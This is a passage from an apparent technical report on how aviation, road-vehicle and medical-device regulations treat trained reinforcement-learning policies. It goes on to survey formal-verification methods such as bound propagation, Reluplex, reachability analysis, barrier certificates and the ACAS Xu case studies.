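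The developer must also be able to trace each version of a model back through its training runs to the raw data. The agency expects the system to record data in service so that the maker can monitor safety and investigators can reconstruct an accident.

### How the objectives would apply to a trained policy

Some of this applies to a frozen RL policy with little change. Developers can keep records of each training run, write requirements for the finished component, and compare its behaviour before and after conversion. They would need to run whole flights for the comparison, because a slightly different command changes the situation in which the next one is given.

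The data objectives fit RL less well, because Issue 02 requires training data to be complete, accurate and correctly labelled, and RL has no labelled data set to check. A developer could apply the objectives to the simulator, as Imrie and colleagues do, but the data it records would depend on which policy was flying. The reward function also needs review, but no step in the W is an obvious place for it. It could be reviewed in step 1, because it expresses what the policy should achieve, or in step 3, because it is a setting of the training algorithm.

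Another objective, numbered LM-04, calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* lists this among the objectives on which EASA puts particular weight, together with evidence that the model is stable across its whole operational design domain (ODD), the declared conditions in which it is meant to work. A generalisation bound is a limit on how much worse a model may perform on new inputs than it did on the data the developer measured. One of the simplest comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics. Suppose that testers run a frozen classifier on $n$ images, drawn independently from the conditions in which it will operate, and that it gets a fraction $\hat{p}$ of them wrong. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of images, its true error rate $p$ satisfies

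$$p \le \hat{p} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 test images and $\delta = 0.01$, the last term is about 0.015. If a classifier got 1% of the images wrong, its true error rate would be at most about 2.5%, at 99% confidence.

The inequality depends on the test cases being independent, and a controller's successive decisions are not. A ten-minute flight at ten decisions a second contains 6,000 decisions but is only one independent trial. For the same 0.015 margin on the proportion of flights that end badly, the developer would need 10,000 separate flights with randomly chosen starting conditions. If those flights are simulated, the bound applies to the simulator, and the developer needs further evidence to extend it to a real aircraft.

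EASA expects applicants to identify a model's training environment, and to qualify it if they want the quality of the training tools to count as evidence for the model. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency prefers applicants to rely on the training environment as little as possible and concentrate on the finished model. This is easier for a classifier, which testers can check against real photographs that are independent of the training software. An RL developer who trains and tests a policy in the same simulator has no such independent check.

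### The joint industry standard

The industry standard intended for machine learning is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of EUROCAE, the European body for aviation electronics standards, and SAE International has worked on it since the committee was created in 2019. The authorities take part, and Bezzecchi and colleagues hope the standard will become the common reference on both sides of the Atlantic, as DO-178C is for ordinary software.

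The committee calls the unit of approval a machine learning constituent. It consists of one or more models and the data processing they need, and the developer treats it as a single item. Safety engineers first carry out the usual hazard assessment. If the constituent would need a level above C, the developer can't use the standard. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides presented to the FAA, gives the technology's novelty as the reason for this limit. The first issue of the standard also covers only supervised models that stop learning before they enter service.

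The draft has moved slowly. SAE's first ballot, which closed in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited outside comments from August until mid-September, when the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. By the autumn of 2026 the standard was still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's page, listed a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

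The committee plans to cover further techniques, including RL, in a second issue. It will first write a report on the considerations that RL raises and the gaps in the first issue, with a target date of 30 June 2027. That report will identify what is missing but won't supply the methods, and the first issue took about seven years, so an applicant with an RL policy is unlikely to have an agreed industry standard before 2028.

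Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worried ED-324 would come too late to support its rulemaking, while the FAA worried that it dealt too much with the development process and too little with the trained model that would fly. EASA did publish NPA 2025-07 while ED-324 was still in draft.

### The FAA's application-by-application approach

The FAA has not drafted a general rule for machine learning. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) commits it to working within existing certification processes, starting with low-risk uses and learning from real projects. When existing guidance doesn't cover part of a project, the agency and the applicant agree on a method for that part and record it in an issue paper.

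Collins Aerospace took its cruising altitude network through this process, beginning with a white paper that described the network and its operating conditions, the training data and procedure, and the test results. The resulting issue paper applies to several of the agency's technical standard orders, which are minimum performance standards for equipment. The network had to meet all the normal requirements for its level. Collins chose a level D function so that Collins and the agency could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence without putting a flight at risk.

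The roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and the FAA will begin with learned AI. This category includes a frozen RL policy, so the American route does not exclude RL by name, as the European drafts nearest to adoption do. Approval is still not easy, because an RL applicant often has no working algorithm to compare the policy with. Collins's engineers could compare their network with the slower algorithm it replaced.

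In meetings with industry, the FAA has described the characteristics of a trained model for which it expects applicants to write requirements and supply evidence. As Bezzecchi and colleagues list them, they are:

- precision, or how closely the output matches the expected output in the data
- behaviour, both inside the operational design domain and outside it
- expected error in use
- the level of confidence in the output
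- sensitivity to changes in the input
- completeness of the data across the valid range of inputs

An RL developer could measure sensitivity much as developers of other machine-learning systems would, by disturbing the inputs and recording how much the commands change. Behaviour outside the operational design domain can also be measured, at least in simulation. Precision and expected error are harder to report because both require a correct output for each input. The nearest substitutes are measures of the whole flight, such as how often the aircraft comes too close to others or leaves its permitted limits. The applicant would have to persuade the FAA to accept these substitutes, and that acceptance would apply only to the applicant's project.

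This flexibility has drawbacks for manufacturers. An issue paper can resolve a problem years before a standard does, but other companies can't rely on it to know whether the same argument will work for them. A manufacturer that sells in both the United States and the European Union may also have to prepare two sets of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues suggest joint pilot projects and wider use of the existing aviation safety agreement between the two, under which each authority can accept some of the other's findings.

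For now, an applicant with a safety-critical RL policy has two practical choices, to negotiate project by project or to place the policy behind a conventional safeguard that provides most of the safety assurance. The standard ASTM F3269 already covers the second approach.

### Standards for road vehicles

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality. It complements ISO 26262 by addressing hazards that occur without a malfunction. These hazards arise because a sensor or algorithm is not good enough, the specification has gaps, or people misuse the system in foreseeable ways.

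The standard divides driving scenarios into four groups, according to whether the developer knows about them and whether the vehicle's behaviour in them is hazardous. The developer tries to reduce the number of known hazardous scenarios by redesigning the system or restricting its use, and looks for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving. Before release, the developer has to argue that the remaining risk from both groups is acceptably low. The same process applies to an RL driving policy as to a hand-written one. For example, a policy that exploits a flaw in its reward function can be hazardous without any malfunction.

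ISO 21448 includes some informative material on machine learning, but ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers training in much more detail. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage its data sets through a dedicated life cycle, build an argument that the component is safe enough, and monitor it after release.

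It is the car industry's closest equivalent to EASA's learning assurance, and it has a similar limitation for RL. Its most detailed provisions concern data sets, although it does not exclude RL. A team that trains a policy in a simulator has to decide for itself how those provisions apply to simulated traffic, the reward function and the data that the policy generates by driving.

Under UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, the developer writes a safety case and an independent assessor checks whether it is complete and well supported. The standard lists many topics that the case should address, including machine learning, but does not require a particular training method or accident rate. The standard has also influenced aviation, since Bezzecchi and colleagues name it among the sources for ED-324.

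All three documents are voluntary unless a law, an authority or a customer requires them. A manufacturer could satisfy them without any regulator examining how it trained a driving policy.

### Laws for automated driving

International vehicle rules come mainly from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in Geneva. Its Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's attention. The original version, for speeds up to 60 km/h, shows how such a rule can define safe behaviour without reference to training. If a slower vehicle cuts in ahead, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision at the moment of intrusion is greater than

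$$\frac{v_{rel}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

where $v_{rel}$ is the difference in speed, provided that the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for long enough beforehand. The first term represents the distance the car needs to lose the speed difference by braking at 6 metres per second squared, expressed as a time to collision. The second allows for delay. If the car is closing at 10 metres per second, it must avoid the collision whenever there is more than about 1.2 seconds to spare. An examiner can test an RL policy against this rule in the same way as any other controller.

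A formula can cover only situations that somebody has thought of, so the regulation also provides for an audit of the maker's design documents and safety processes. The auditor may ask about training, but the regulation has no specific criteria for judging the answer.

A draft UN regulation on automated driving systems would cover many more kinds of road and vehicle. The World Forum's working party on automated vehicles endorsed the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the Forum's June session for a vote. New UN regulations usually enter into force at least six months after adoption, so early 2027 is the earliest realistic date. The draft relies on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management system, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring in service. It compares the system with a competent and careful human driver. It is technology-neutral, so it neither excludes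 RL nor sets conditions for training with it.

The European Union already has its own rules for fully automated vehicles. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 is based on similar evidence and originally covered only vehicles produced in small series.

In the United States, no federal safety standard covers the competence of a driving policy. The existing standards cover features such as brakes, lighting and crash protection. If a car has ordinary controls and meets these standards, its maker can certify it without giving NHTSA any evidence about the software that drives it. Vehicles that don't meet the standards, for example because they have no steering wheel, need an exemption, normally limited by law to 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer. Since 2021, NHTSA has also ordered companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving systems, which gives it evidence about results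 after vehicles are on the road. States can add their own conditions, and California requires permits for testing and commercial use.

None of the binding road rules therefore sets criteria for how developers train a policy. Developers are free to use new methods, but the authority has to detect problems such as a badly chosen reward function from the vehicle's behaviour or from documents the maker volunteers.

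### Medical devices in the United States

Under a 2016 law, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device and so falls outside the FDA's supervision. To qualify, the software must, among other conditions, let the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation. An RL policy that recommends a drug dose without showing why would have difficulty meeting that condition, so it is more likely to fall under the FDA's supervision.

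The FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans covers changes to a device after authorization. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022. The manufacturer's procedure for making the planned changes has to cover data, retraining, performance tests and how updates reach users. A plan can include updates that install automatically, but it can't change the device's intended use.

The maker of a policy that adjusts insulin doses might want to retrain it on new patient records every few months. A plan could allow the network's weights to change while holding the maximum dose and the patient group fixed, and could require each new version to pass a test on separate patients before release. Although every retrained policy is a new model, the agency would review the retraining procedure in advance instead of each resulting policy. The test is hard to write. A developer can score a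 new diagnostic network against known diagnoses, but there are no records of what would have happened to past patients under doses they did not receive.

In January 2025, the FDA also published draft guidance on the whole life cycle of AI-enabled devices. It recommends that a submission describe the model, the data used to develop and test it, its performance in different groups of patients, and the plan for monitoring it in use. The manufacturer should also explain the reference standard, meaning the accepted correct answer used to measure performance. Such a standard suits a program that finds tumours better than one that chooses treatments. The draft treats devices that use RL like any other AI-enabled device, and has no separate test for reward functions or simulated patients.

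No treatment policy trained by RL is publicly known to have FDA authorization. The agency's list of AI-enabled devices, which passed 1,000 entries in 2025, does not rule one out, because it does not record how developers trained each product. Researchers at Siemens have used RL to train programs that find anatomical landmarks in scans, and an authorized imaging product could contain such a program without its entry showing it. That program would carry less risk than a policy that chose drugs or doses, because a doctor can see whether a landmark is in the right place.

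### Medical devices in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. Manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess devices. The regulation places software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa or higher. The software is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and in class III, the strictest class, if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Closed-loop devices, which measure a patient's condition and adjust treatment by themselves, are also generally in class III.

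These classes depend on what the device does, so using RL doesn't change a device's class. The regulation doesn't name any training method, but it requires developers to follow the state of the art and software to give repeatable and reliable results. A frozen policy can meet the requirement for repeatable and reliable results more easily than one that continues to learn.

A new technical specification, ISO/TS 24971-2, will soon give manufacturers more detailed advice on applying ISO 14971, the general standard for managing the risks of medical devices, to machine learning. It was approved for publication in June 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute (ISS) catalogue entry, *ISO TS 24971-2 ED1*. It gives guidance on an existing process, so it will not create a new approval requirement.

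### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies across industries. Its main technical requirements, in Chapter III, Section 2, apply to "high-risk" systems and cover risk management, data governance, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk systems include AI safety components of products that need independent assessment under certain EU laws.

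The Commission's 2021 proposal listed reinforcement learning among the techniques it would cover. In the final text, legislators replaced that list with a general definition of an AI system, which does not depend on the type of training and still includes RL. The data provisions refer to training, validation and testing data sets, so they raise the same question about simulators as the aviation and road documents. For systems that keep learning in service, developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed back into later inputs.

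As passed in 2024, the Act would have applied its high-risk requirements to stand-alone uses, such as systems for hiring staff, from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, mainly because the supporting standards were not ready.

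The Act affects the three sectors differently. It applies directly to medical devices, and the notified bodies that assess these devices would check the AI requirements together with the medical ones. In December 2025, however, the Commission proposed moving medical devices into the group of products that the Act regulates only through their own sector's rules.

Aircraft and cars are already in that group. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law, Regulation 2018/1139, so that the Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes certain new rules on aviation safety. Articles 107 and 109 do the same for vehicle approval. An aircraft manufacturer will therefore meet the requirements in the form that EASA and the Commission give them, rather than apply for a separate AI Act certificate. EASA says NPA 2025-07 is its response to the duty in Article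 108. The proposal doesn't yet cover RL, so no detailed aviation rules apply the Act's general requirements to controllers trained with it.

### Current rules and their treatment of RL

The table gives the position in the autumn of 2026, except where an entry names a different date.

| Sector | Instrument | Status | Treatment of RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, EU | EASA Concept Paper Issue 02 | Guidance since March 2024, not binding by itself | Not covered |
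| Aviation, EU | NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, comments closed March 2026 | Not covered, extension planned |
| Aviation, EU | Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance, comments closed August 2026 | Covered for the first time |
| Aviation, international | ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, target 31 December 2026 | Excluded from issue 1, gap analysis due 30 June 2027 |
| Aviation, US | FAA roadmap and issue papers | In use, case by case | Not excluded if the policy is frozen, no RL-specific method |
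| Road, international | ISO 21448 | Published 2022, voluntary | Applies to hazardous behaviour from any training method |
| Road, international | ISO/PAS 8800 | Published December 2024, voluntary | Examines training, mainly through data sets |
| Road, mainly US | UL 4600 | Third edition 2023, voluntary | Developer addresses training in the safety case |
| Road, UN | Regulation No. 157 | In force since January 2021 | No criteria for training |
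| Road, UN | Regulation on automated driving systems | Draft sent for a vote in June 2026 | No criteria for training |
| Road, US | Federal safety standards and crash reporting | In force | No criteria for training |
| Medicine, US | FDA guidance on change control plans | Final, not binding | Can cover planned retraining of a policy |
| Medicine, US | FDA guidance on the AI life cycle | Published as a draft in January 2025 | General questions about training, none specific to RL |
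| Medicine, EU | Medical Device Regulation | Applies since May 2021 | No separate provisions |
| Medicine, international | ISO/TS 24971-2 | Approved for publication June 2026, voluntary | Guidance on machine learning risks in general |
| All three, EU | AI Act | In force since August 2024, high-risk duties phased in later | Included in the general definition of AI, applied to aircraft and cars through sector rules |

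## Mathematical proofs about trained policies

Tests of a policy cover only the situations that somebody tried. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set, even if the set is infinite. If $\pi$ is the policy, $X$ the set of inputs and $P$ the property, the claim to prove is

$$P(x, \pi(x)) \text{ holds for every } x \in X$$

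For a policy that steers a drone away from other aircraft, $X$ might be every situation in which an intruder is close and directly ahead, and $P$ might be that the policy commands a turn. A proof of this claim covers only property $P$, and only for situations in $X$. It also applies to a model, which consists of the network's equations and, if the claim concerns where the drone ends up, equations for the drone's motion.

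Verifiers, the programs that search for such proofs, need the weights of a frozen policy but not its training history. Results for other networks therefore carry over to policies trained by RL. This matters because the best-studied example, the ACAS X family of aircraft collision avoidance systems, did not come from RL.

### Bounding the output of a network

Most of the networks in this literature are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Suppose that a small policy has one input $x$, between 0.4 and 0.6, and that its output is

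$$\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5) + \text{ReLU}(0.5 - x)$$

The safety requirement is that the output never exceeds 0.15. The requirement is met because the output equals the distance between $x$ and 0.5, which is at most 0.1.

Bound propagation is a way to prove such claims by passing a whole range of inputs through the network at once. The simplest version uses intervals:

1. $x - 0.5$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so the first ReLU gives between 0 and 0.1.
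2. $0.5 - x$ also lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so the second ReLU gives between 0 and 0.1.
3. The sum therefore lies between 0 and 0.2.

Since 0.2 is more than 0.15, the requirement is not proved, even though it is true. The calculation assumes that both ReLUs can reach 0.1 together, although one reaches it only at $x = 0.6$ and the other only at $x = 0.4$. Errors of this kind can only make the bounds too wide, so a proof by intervals is valid, but a failed attempt is not evidence that the policy is unsafe.

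Linear bounds do better because they keep track of how each term depends on $x$. For $z$ between −0.1 and 0.1, $\text{ReLU}(z)$ is never above the straight line $0.5z + 0.05$. Adding the lines for the two ReLUs gives

$$0.5(x - 0.5) + 0.05 + 0.5(0.5 - x) + 0.05 = 0.1$$

The $x$ terms cancel and the requirement is proved. Larger networks are rarely this easy to verify, because each line is a little too high and the excess builds up from layer to layer. Verifiers then split the problem into pieces and bound each one separately, a method called branch-and-bound. In the example, splitting the range at 0.5 leaves only one ReLU above zero in each half, so even plain intervals give a maximum of 0.1.

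According to *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), the best verifiers for single networks combine linear bounds with branch-and-bound and process many subproblems in parallel on graphics processors. The same calculation around a single input can give a certified robustness radius, a distance within which no disturbance to that input changes the action.

### Exact solvers

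An exact solver treats each ReLU as a choice between two cases, active (the input passes through) and inactive (the output is zero). Once every choice is fixed, the network is linear and standard methods can decide whether the property can fail. Each ReLU doubles the number of combinations, so 300 ReLUs give about $2 \times 10^{90}$. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

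The Reluplex solver avoids most of the combinations. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, to search for an input that breaks the property. It starts with trial values that may violate some of the ReLUs, repairs them one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repairing it five times. In the experiments, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others. The property holds if the search runs out of possibilities. If the search finds a violation, engineers have a specific input on which the policy fails, which is more useful than a bound that is too wide.

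Reluplex uses ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, because exact fractions would make it at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error but could not guarantee that rounding would never produce a false proof. An applicant who relied on such a tool would have to address this risk when qualifying the tool.

### Following the policy over many steps

The methods above prove things about one decision. To prove that a drone avoids collisions, a verifier has to include its motion and follow the loop of state, command and new state. Akinwande and colleagues write one step as

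$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \left(F(x_t) + B\,u(x_t) + \epsilon\right)\delta$$

where $F$ describes how the system moves by itself, $u$ is the network's command, $B$ is the effect of the command, $\epsilon$ is a bounded disturbance and $\delta$ is the length of the step. Reachability analysis starts with the set of all permitted initial states and computes a set that contains every state possible one step later, then repeats this. If none of these sets touches the unsafe region, the system is safe for the number of steps computed.

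Each set is slightly too large, and the next step begins from the enlarged set, so errors grow over time. A survey, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), describes this as a significant weakness of the early methods. Boxes add particularly large errors when the system turns, because a box drawn around a tilted box is larger than the original. Verifiers can also work backwards from the unsafe region, but *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that pushing sets backwards through a network is hard. Its algorithm combines forward and backward analysis.

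Akinwande and colleagues tested their own tool, CLIPPER, and five others on 12 standard tasks from a 2025 competition. In four of the tasks, the required property turned out to be false. The table shows how long the tools took to prove the property in the other eight.

| Task | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | Fastest other tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 10.0 s |
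| Oscillating cart (TORA 1) | 4 | 20 | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | 2.4 s |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 s | 7.4 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No proof | No proof |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | No proof | No proof |

The largest system with a proof has six state variables. A simple model of a rigid aircraft needs twelve, for its position, orientation and their rates of change, and no tool could prove the twelve-variable quadrotor safe. CLIPPER did bound the motion of a twelve-variable aeroplane, but the property to be proved was one of the false ones. No tool could prove the docking task safe either, though it has only four variables, so size is not the only obstacle. All these proofs cover the state at separate moments, not the motion in between, and none covers more than 50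 steps. At ten decisions a second, that would be five seconds of flight.

Developers can also choose a type of policy that is easier to verify. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses controllers that can be written exactly as Boolean circuits. These divide the inputs into a finite number of cells, so the verifier doesn't have to bound neurons over a continuous range. When a proof fails, the method identifies the part of the circuit that has to change and patches it. A certifier might find such a patch easier to assess than a retrained network.

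### Certificate functions

A certificate function can prove safety for an unlimited time without following every step. The most common kind is a barrier certificate. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function that separates the unsafe states from all the states the system can reach. In one formulation, a function $B$ is zero or negative in every initial state, is positive in every unsafe state, and can never rise above zero while the policy is in control.

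Take a car approaching a wall at speed $v$ and distance $d$. A suitable function is

$$B(d, v) = \frac{v^2}{2a} - d$$

The first term is the distance the car needs to stop if it brakes at a rate $a$. With $v = 20$ metres per second and $a = 5$ metres per second squared, this is 40 metres. $B$ is therefore negative while the car has room to spare, and positive if it has gone through the wall. If the policy brakes at a rate $b$, then $d$ shrinks at rate $v$ and $v$ falls at rate $b$, so

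$$\frac{dB}{dt} = v\left(1 - \frac{b}{a}\right)$$

This is zero or negative whenever $b$ is at least $a$, so the car can never hit the wall if the policy brakes at rate $a$ or harder whenever $B$ is at or just below zero. A network verifier can check this condition because it concerns single decisions.

It is hard to find a suitable $B$ by hand for a complicated system, so researchers train a second network to act as $B$, penalising it wherever it breaks one of the conditions at a sampled state. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) points out that this training does not by itself produce a certificate, since the network may break the conditions between the samples. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) also treats separate verification as essential. Kranzlmüller and colleagues combine training and verification by calculating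 the training error over whole sets of states, so that an error of zero is itself a proof. They report that the method scales well with the number of state variables.

A certifier needs to check which claim a paper has proved. The GCBF+ method, for example, comes with a theorem that any function meeting certain conditions keeps any number of vehicles safe. But according to *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, nobody verified that the trained network meets those conditions.

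*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) also covers Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system settles instead of drifting away. It lists incomplete observations, real-world validation and finding certificates for large systems among the remaining obstacles to deployment. Engineers also use barrier functions to correct unsafe commands during flight, which does not require a proof about the policy itself.

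### Distilling a policy into a decision tree

A developer can replace a network with a simpler model and verify that model instead. In policy distillation, the developer records what the trained policy does in many situations and trains a decision tree to imitate it. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the intruder aircraft is closer than 5,000 feet, and each path through the questions ends in one command. Each endpoint covers a fixed range of each input, so a verifier can check a property of single decisions one endpoint at a time. A reviewer can also follow the reasons for a command, at least if the tree is small, but a full tree that is 20 questions deep has about a million endpoints.

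The proof covers the tree and not the original network, so the tree must be the controller that is deployed. The tree may also imitate the network poorly. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, tried to fit trees to the decision logic of ACAS Xu, the ACAS X version for unmanned aircraft. Trees of up to 100 MB chose the wrong action in more than 6% of states, while a network of 2.4 MB was more accurate. They were compressing a table rather than distilling an RL policy, but the difficulty is similar. A tree needs many small boxes to follow a slanted or curved boundary between two actions.

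### ACAS X as a planning problem

Large airliners must carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, and ACAS X is its intended successor. The version for large crewed aircraft, ACAS Xa, gives pilots advisories to climb or descend. ACAS Xu can also advise turns. Its horizontal logic uses seven variables: the distance and bearing of the intruder, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It issues one of five advisories, either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

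The designers modelled an encounter as an MDP and solved it by dynamic programming, which is planning with a known model and involves no trial and error. The designers supply the transition probabilities, and the algorithm works out a score $Q(s,a)$ for every advisory $a$ in every state $s$. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the update as

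$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $R$ is the reward and $T$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$. The algorithm starts with zeros and repeats the update until the scores settle. RL can learn the same kind of scores from experience when the probabilities are unknown or there are too many states to list. Here the states fit in a table, and the industry standards DO-385 (for ACAS Xa) and DO-386 (for ACAS Xu) now specify the two systems.

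The tables were too large for the aircraft's computers. The raw horizontal table for ACAS Xu took up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers reduced it by a factor of 180, to 120 million states, but it still took up more than 2 GB. Julian and colleagues judged that older certified hardware needed something below 120 MB, so they trained a network to reproduce the table's scores.

When trained with the usual error measure, the network reproduced only 72–74% of the table's turn advisories, because the two best scores are often close and a small error can swap them. Penalising such errors more heavily raised the share to 90–94%. In simulated encounters, the network then outperformed the table on most measures. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the network smoothing out the jumps between table entries. The developers later replaced it with 45 smaller networks that run faster, one for each combination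 of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation.

### Reluplex and whole encounters

Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties of these 45 prototype networks, each of which has 300 ReLUs. Earlier verifiers had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. For two properties, Reluplex proved that the 42 networks tested would never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead. Checking another property took about 110 hours of computing for 41 networks and timed out on the other four. For one network, the solver found an input where the advice differed from the table's, confirming a fault already seen in simulations.

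Researchers still use these networks as a benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes 186 checks on them and allows 116 seconds for each, whereas the original checks took from seconds to days.

Each of the ten properties concerns a single decision, and Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties sanity checks. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the same networks over whole encounters. They generously assumed perfect sensors, an immediate response to every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They rounded each state to a grid before giving it to the networks, then worked backwards from every near-collision to see whether the networks' advisories could have led to it.

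Bak and Tran found near-collisions in less than a minute, and these also occurred with the original networks, without any rounding. In one case, the drone was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it when the network turned it back into danger. Some of these cases would have been hard to find by random simulation. When the aircraft began at different altitudes, Bak and Tran's simulations produced about one near-collision in every 20 million encounters.

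The researchers obtained a proof for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which took 3.7 million cases and 32 minutes. The proof applies to the version that rounds its inputs. A speed of 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots, faster than airliners normally cruise. The researchers also found that the original networks allowed a near-collision at 964 feet per second.

### Safety Nets

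*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, an August 2026 study from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), instead records the network's mistakes. The researchers train a network to reproduce the table, run it on every state in the table, and store each wrong answer in a smaller table of exceptions. In operation, the software checks the exceptions first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

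The DLR team tested this on HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, two simplified open-source systems that Julian and Kochenderfer built because parts of ACAS X were not public. One simplification is to fix the horizontal aircraft speeds, which removes two of the seven variables. In the table below, the first six rows come from *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the original sizes come from Julian and Kochenderfer, and the last row is a simple calculation from the number of states.

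| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| States in the grid | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| States the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size of the Safety Net | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Original table of scores | 40.6 MB | 1.22 GB |
| Table of best advisories, one byte each | About 2 MiB | About 35 MiB |

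The study reports that the Safety Nets reduce storage by almost three orders of magnitude for the horizontal system and slightly more than one for the vertical system, relative to the 4 GiB that the far larger ACAS X table would need. Compared with their own tables of scores, they are about eight and five times smaller, respectively. The networks learn only the best advisory, not the scores, and a plain list of best advisories would be smaller than either network at its published size. The DLR team estimates that more efficient storage would shrink the vertical network to about 20 MiB, so the method could still be worthwhile.

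*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) achieves exact compression without a neural network. A binary decision diagram is a graph of yes-or-no questions about the bits of the state that stores identical branches only once. The diagrams reproduce every advisory in five ACAS Xu tables and reduce each table from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB. However, like the DLR Safety Nets, they discard the scores, which ACAS Xu needs to combine advice about several intruders.

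The Safety Nets study also claims 100% correct output, which is true on the grid because the team checked every state there and stored every error. In flight, however, the aircraft will almost always be between grid points, and the software rounds its state to the nearest one. If the horizontal grid's 41 bearings are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart and rounding can shift a bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 10,000 feet away, this is a sideways error of nearly 800 feet, and the systems define a near-collision as a horizontal separation of less than 500 feet. An earlier Safety Net design came with a proof of agreement over continuous regions, but only for one pair of speeds and for aircraft at the same altitude.

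Here, too, "correct" means "the same as the table". The study argues that this satisfies EASA's objective on generalisation bounds because the team measured the same data the system will meet. That is reasonable if the grid is the whole input space, but any inputs between grid points are unmeasured. Determining whether the table's advice prevents collisions requires a separate analysis of whole encounters.

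The method does not extend to most RL policies, because they have no table of right answers to check against.

### What a proof leaves open

The property being proved may be wrong. Boniol and colleagues checked the Reluplex properties against the ACAS Xu tables and found that several do not hold. Katz and colleagues had proved that one network advises a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. The tables break this rule in some cases where the previous advisory was already a right turn. The tables might be faulty, or the rule might be too strict for an aircraft that is already turning away. Someone who understands the operation has to decide which is the case, because a verifier cannot.

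The properties may also leave out much of what matters. Boniol and colleagues found that five of the prototype networks matched the tables in only 57–70% of the states that called for a turn. Some of the mismatch may come from a difference in tables, as the ones used in this comparison have about 450 million states in total and the one that Julian and colleagues compressed had 120 million. Even so, proofs of a few properties would not have revealed such a large disagreement.

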